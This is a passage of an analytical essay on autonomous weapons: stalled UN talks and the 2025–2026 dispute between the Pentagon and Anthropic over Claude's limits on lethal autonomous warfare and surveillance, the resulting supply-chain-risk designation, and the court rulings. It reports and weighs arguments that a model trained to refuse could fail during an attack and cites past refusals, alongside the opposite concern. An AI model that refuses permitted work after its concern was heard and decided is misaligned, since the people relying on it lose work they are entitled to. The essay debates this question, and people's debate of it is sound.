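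Russia also objected to the rules of procedure. Diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) said these objections caused some formal sessions to be cancelled. The delegates argued over a few words until after four on Saturday morning, then gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". One diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

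Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots argue in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that states should act before these weapons become entrenched in military practice. The dangers they name include unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and the erosion of accountability. A News reports that the UN human rights office said weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations without a prohibition.

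The argument about entrenchment is the strongest of these, and the unspoken norm that Bode and Watts describe in air defence supports it. A similar norm could form around searching drones if armies use them for another ten years before anyone writes a rule. The argument about criminals is weaker, since criminals do not obey treaties, but a prohibition could still make the weapons scarcer by restricting who makes and exports them.

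The United States and Russia, by contrast, have long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. That law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but it does not settle questions that states have argued about in Geneva, such as how old a commander's information may be when a munition strikes, or whether an army may let software select people as targets at all. National guidelines can settle these questions, and the Pentagon's directive settles some of them quite well. But a defense secretary can rewrite such guidelines, or let the deputy waive them, without asking any other country. Between 2012 and 2023, for example, the Pentagon extended the directive's exemptions to cover the defense of uncrewed boats.

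A more practical worry, and a serious one for a country that expects an invasion, is that rules would bind the states that obey them and leave their enemies free. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, although Ukraine is fighting a larger army and relies on drones more than almost any other country. Its position suggests that at least some governments can imagine rules that would still let them defend themselves, perhaps because a ban on targeting people would not affect an interceptor that rams a Shahed drone.

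Some observers and former officers want states to prepare for negotiations outside the convention, where no single country could block them. States negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty that way after the convention had produced only limited restrictions on mines. Such a treaty could be much stricter than anything Russia and the United States would accept in Geneva, but it would bind them only if they joined, and neither has joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Members could also leave when they felt threatened, as five European states bordering or close to Russia did with the Mine Ban Treaty.

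## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over exceptions for defence

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, wrote limits on the use of its software into its contract terms for the Pentagon. The terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits. The argument that followed was partly about whether a ban on autonomous weapons could make an exception for defence.

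The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed background. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. When the Pentagon demanded a contract for "all lawful uses", the company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. It had no technical means of enforcing them, because it cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do and cannot alter a model or shut it down after deployment.

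### The missile and the sleeping base

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. He is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, unless the weapon is exempt. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports his side of the talks, as he told it on a podcast in early March 2026.

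In one of Michael's scenarios, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He was thinking of Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system with weapons in space. He said that a human operator might not be able to make out the target, but an automatic response would carry little risk because it would take place in space, against an object that was itself attacking. As his other example, he asked who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones by itself while the soldiers on a base are asleep.

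Few people would object to automated defence in either scenario, because the target has nobody on board, an attack is under way and there is very little time. But the scenarios leave out what a language model would contribute. Ships' guns have fired at missiles automatically for decades without one, so a person can accept the use of the laser and still doubt that Claude should aim it.

### Conflicting accounts of Anthropic's answer

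In early December 2025, Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about hypersonic missiles. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration, who said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during an attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft the company proposed would have allowed missile defence "and similar uses".

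Michael himself has given two versions. In a March 24 court declaration, he said that at a December 4 meeting Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them "in real time" for permission to cross one of their limits. On the podcast, he said Anthropic had agreed to an exception for the missile, then another for a drone swarm.

The podcast version supports Anthropic on the main point, its willingness to make exceptions for defence. Both versions could be true if the remark about calling came before the written exceptions, or if the call was meant for cases nobody had foreseen. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions apart from the usage limits themselves. Her finding makes a standing demand for approval unlikely, but it does not establish what anyone said on December 4.

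### Whether the exception can be written down

The two sides exchanged draft contract language for three months, and the public knows only some of the phrases. Even these give different results. The usage policy banned "lethal autonomous warfare". Amodei's later public statement spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", which it defined as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. The following table applies both phrases, the exception that Anthropic's spokesman described, and the Pentagon's own exemption from senior review to four cases:

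| Case | "Lethal autonomous warfare"? | "Fully autonomous weapon"? | "Missile defense and similar uses"? | Exempt under the Pentagon's directive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile intercepted in space | Probably not, since nobody is on board | Yes, if nobody can intervene | Yes | Unclear, since it protects a country and not a base |
| Laser against drones over a base | Probably not | Not if a guard can stop it | Probably | Yes, if a guard can stop it |
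| Automatic gun against a crewed bomber attacking a base | Yes | Not if a guard can stop it | Arguable | Yes, if a guard can stop it |
| Drone that hunts a missile crew after a launch | Yes | Yes, if nobody can intervene | Probably not | No |

The ban on *lethal* autonomous warfare, read literally, may not have covered either of Michael's scenarios, so neither would have needed an exception. The bomber is a harder case because it is attacking, but people will die if the gun hits it. The phrase "similar uses" leaves unclear whether shooting it down resembles missile defence.

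Michael complained that he could not go through such cases one by one. "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for, he said. This is a good objection to a list of scenarios, but a weaker one to a general rule, such as one that lets software select and attack uncrewed objects approaching a defended place. That rule would cover the missile, the drone swarm and things nobody mentioned in the talks, such as an underwater drone heading for a pier. It would not cover the bomber, which the two sides would have had to bargain over.

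Any rule will eventually produce a bad result, but the agreement ran for two years, so the parties could have revised the wording long before twenty years had passed. The Pentagon also wrote its own exception for defence into its directive and widened it in 2023. Officials could do that without asking anyone outside the government, whereas a change to Anthropic's terms needed Anthropic's consent. The Pentagon's stronger objection is therefore to sharing control over the wording.

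The talks suggest that a compromise was possible. On March 4, the day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a security risk, Michael said of the latest draft in an email to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." The email does not show whether weapons or surveillance was still in dispute.

### What each side argued

Michael said he needed a "reliable, steady partner" who would not "wig out in the middle" of a project on autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official told Albergotti that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception". Both arguments are about dependability, because an officer who relies on a tool has to know beforehand that it will be available, and that is less certain if the supplier can reinterpret its terms.

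Hegseth also appealed to democracy, writing that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gives a more moderate version of this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical software reserving control over lawful military uses.

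Anthropic's argument was mainly about reliability and oversight. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on February 26, Amodei (2026) called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and said that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical. But he considered today's most advanced AI systems too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, and said the company would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He also said that without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to exercise the judgement that professional soldiers do. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

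Amodei did not reject autonomous weapons in principle. He also did not distinguish attack from defence, and his argument applies to both, because an unreliable laser defending a base could hit a light aircraft. Anthropic's willingness to allow missile defence still makes sense if how reliable a weapon must be depends on what it could hit by mistake. Michael made the same assumption when he called a shot in space low risk. He said the military was developing procedures that would allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

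Besides its engineering concerns, Anthropic told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". An objection based on reliability should lapse once the models are good enough, which is hard to test, but one based on values might remain. The Pentagon had some reason to wonder which objection it was dealing with, even though Amodei's emails explained the limits by how these particular models behave and fail.

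### The ultimatum and the designation

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Relations worsened after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, that month. According to Albergotti, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir, a contractor that used Claude, about the model's role in the raid, and a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denies having expressed concern. Nobody disputes that Amodei later told the Pentagon he had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

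Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until the afternoon of February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could force the company to provide Claude without limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

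Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which Congress had passed to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

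### Two courts, two answers

The law at issue in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. On August 27 Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from another supplier.

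The second law refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. On September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Unlike Judge Lin, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements.

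Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" must mean something hostile or deceptive, like the words around it, and that otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction it dislikes.

The dispute began over contract terms, but the appeal ruling was based on how Anthropic trained Claude. An officer facing a missile attack could use Claude immediately in breach of contract and explain himself to lawyers later, but if the model had been trained to refuse, he might be unable to use it when he needed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment. The court considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, and it cited past refusals that Anthropic had later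 resolved.

A refusal during an attack would be a serious failure, and the Pentagon is right to guard against it. Testing can partly address this risk, because the department and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise or whether an exception for defence would have worked.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had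 reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, other parts of the government have expanded their dealings with the company. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes an agreement of October 27 that offers Claude at a discount to federal, state and local agencies.

### Limits that other companies set and dropped

Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael. OpenAI published an extract from its agreement, which allows use for all lawful purposes but says the Pentagon will not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon largely writes these rules, so a new directive requiring less human control would also weaken OpenAI's limit. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's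 announced safeguards "safety theater", though OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the business Anthropic was losing.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the Pentagon to analyse drone video. Google let the contract lapse and published its own principles, which ruled out weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, but allowed military work in areas such as cybersecurity and training. An anti-missile laser could arguably have been allowed, since its purpose is to destroy missiles. A system for finding snipers would have been harder to justify, even on a base under attack. The principles thus depended more on whether a technology targeted people or objects than on whether its use was offensive or defensive.

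In February 2025 Google removed the list of excluded uses. Its executives wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer rules out weapons.

OpenAI came closer to a limit based on defence. Its policies banned all military use until January 2024, when it dropped that ban but continued to prohibit using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, the maker of Lattice, on systems that detect and respond to attacking drones, and it presented the project as a way to protect American personnel. *The Washington Post* reported that some employees asked how the company could be sure that the same systems would not also target aircraft with pilots,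 which is the bomber case from the table. Just over a year later, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's general terms.

These examples show that a company can write a usable limit, though some borderline cases are hard, and that it can easily remove one. Google's list lasted less than seven years, and no voter or legislature had a say in adopting or removing it.

### Whether a supplier's limits add accountability

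Hegseth's argument about elected government is a serious one. If a missile hit a city because a contract had kept the right software out of the interceptor, voters could not remove Anthropic's chief executive, but they could still hold officials to account for signing that contract or failing to find another supplier. A company's limit amounts to a veto only if the buyer has no other supplier. Hegseth himself said that he had many other vendors, and three of them accepted his terms. The Pentagon had less choice in the short run, because in February Claude was one of the few AI models available for classified work. If every leading company adopted the same limit, they would in effect be making military policy without having been elected.

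The timing of a supplier's control also matters. Terms fixed in advance leave the decision to use a weapon with officers, who know what they have agreed to. If an officer had to phone the company during an attack, as Michael says Anthropic wanted, the company would share in the decision whether to fire. It would do so without the officer's view of the attack or any duty to answer to the people under the missile. Anthropic denies having asked for this, and it would have been wrong to ask.

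But "all lawful uses" does not let voters decide either. Congress has not said how much human control an autonomous weapon needs, so most of the detailed limits come from the Pentagon's own directive, which officials can waive and which a presidential memorandum has ordered them to update. *Lawfare*, an American publication on law and security, argued in a piece that Albergotti cites that Congress should set these rules instead of leaving a defense secretary and a chief executive to haggle over them. This would answer the democratic objection better than either side's position. A statute could allow software to select uncrewed objects that are attacking and require more human control for anything else. It would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and voters could read it, whereas contracts are much harder to inspect. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle,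 2026) draws on records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that Biddle's publication, *The Intercept*, had to sue to obtain.

Suppliers can also add accountability by saying what their product cannot do. Amodei's statement is the kind of warning that, on Sparrow's view, shifts responsibility from the programmers to the army. If the Pentagon later put a similar model into a weapon that selects human targets, and the weapon killed the wrong people, the officials who approved it could hardly claim that they hadn't been warned, even if the company had no power to forbid the use.

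The best reason to worry about how the Pentagon treated Anthropic is that it may discourage suppliers from being open about their models' weaknesses, which they usually learn of first. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic argues the appeal ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The majority would reply that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over a contract term and left it free to speak. But a supplier that considers its software unsafe for some use will often express this as a contract term. If it expects to lose its government business for insisting on that term, it may instead mention the problem deep in a long document, where it is easy to miss.
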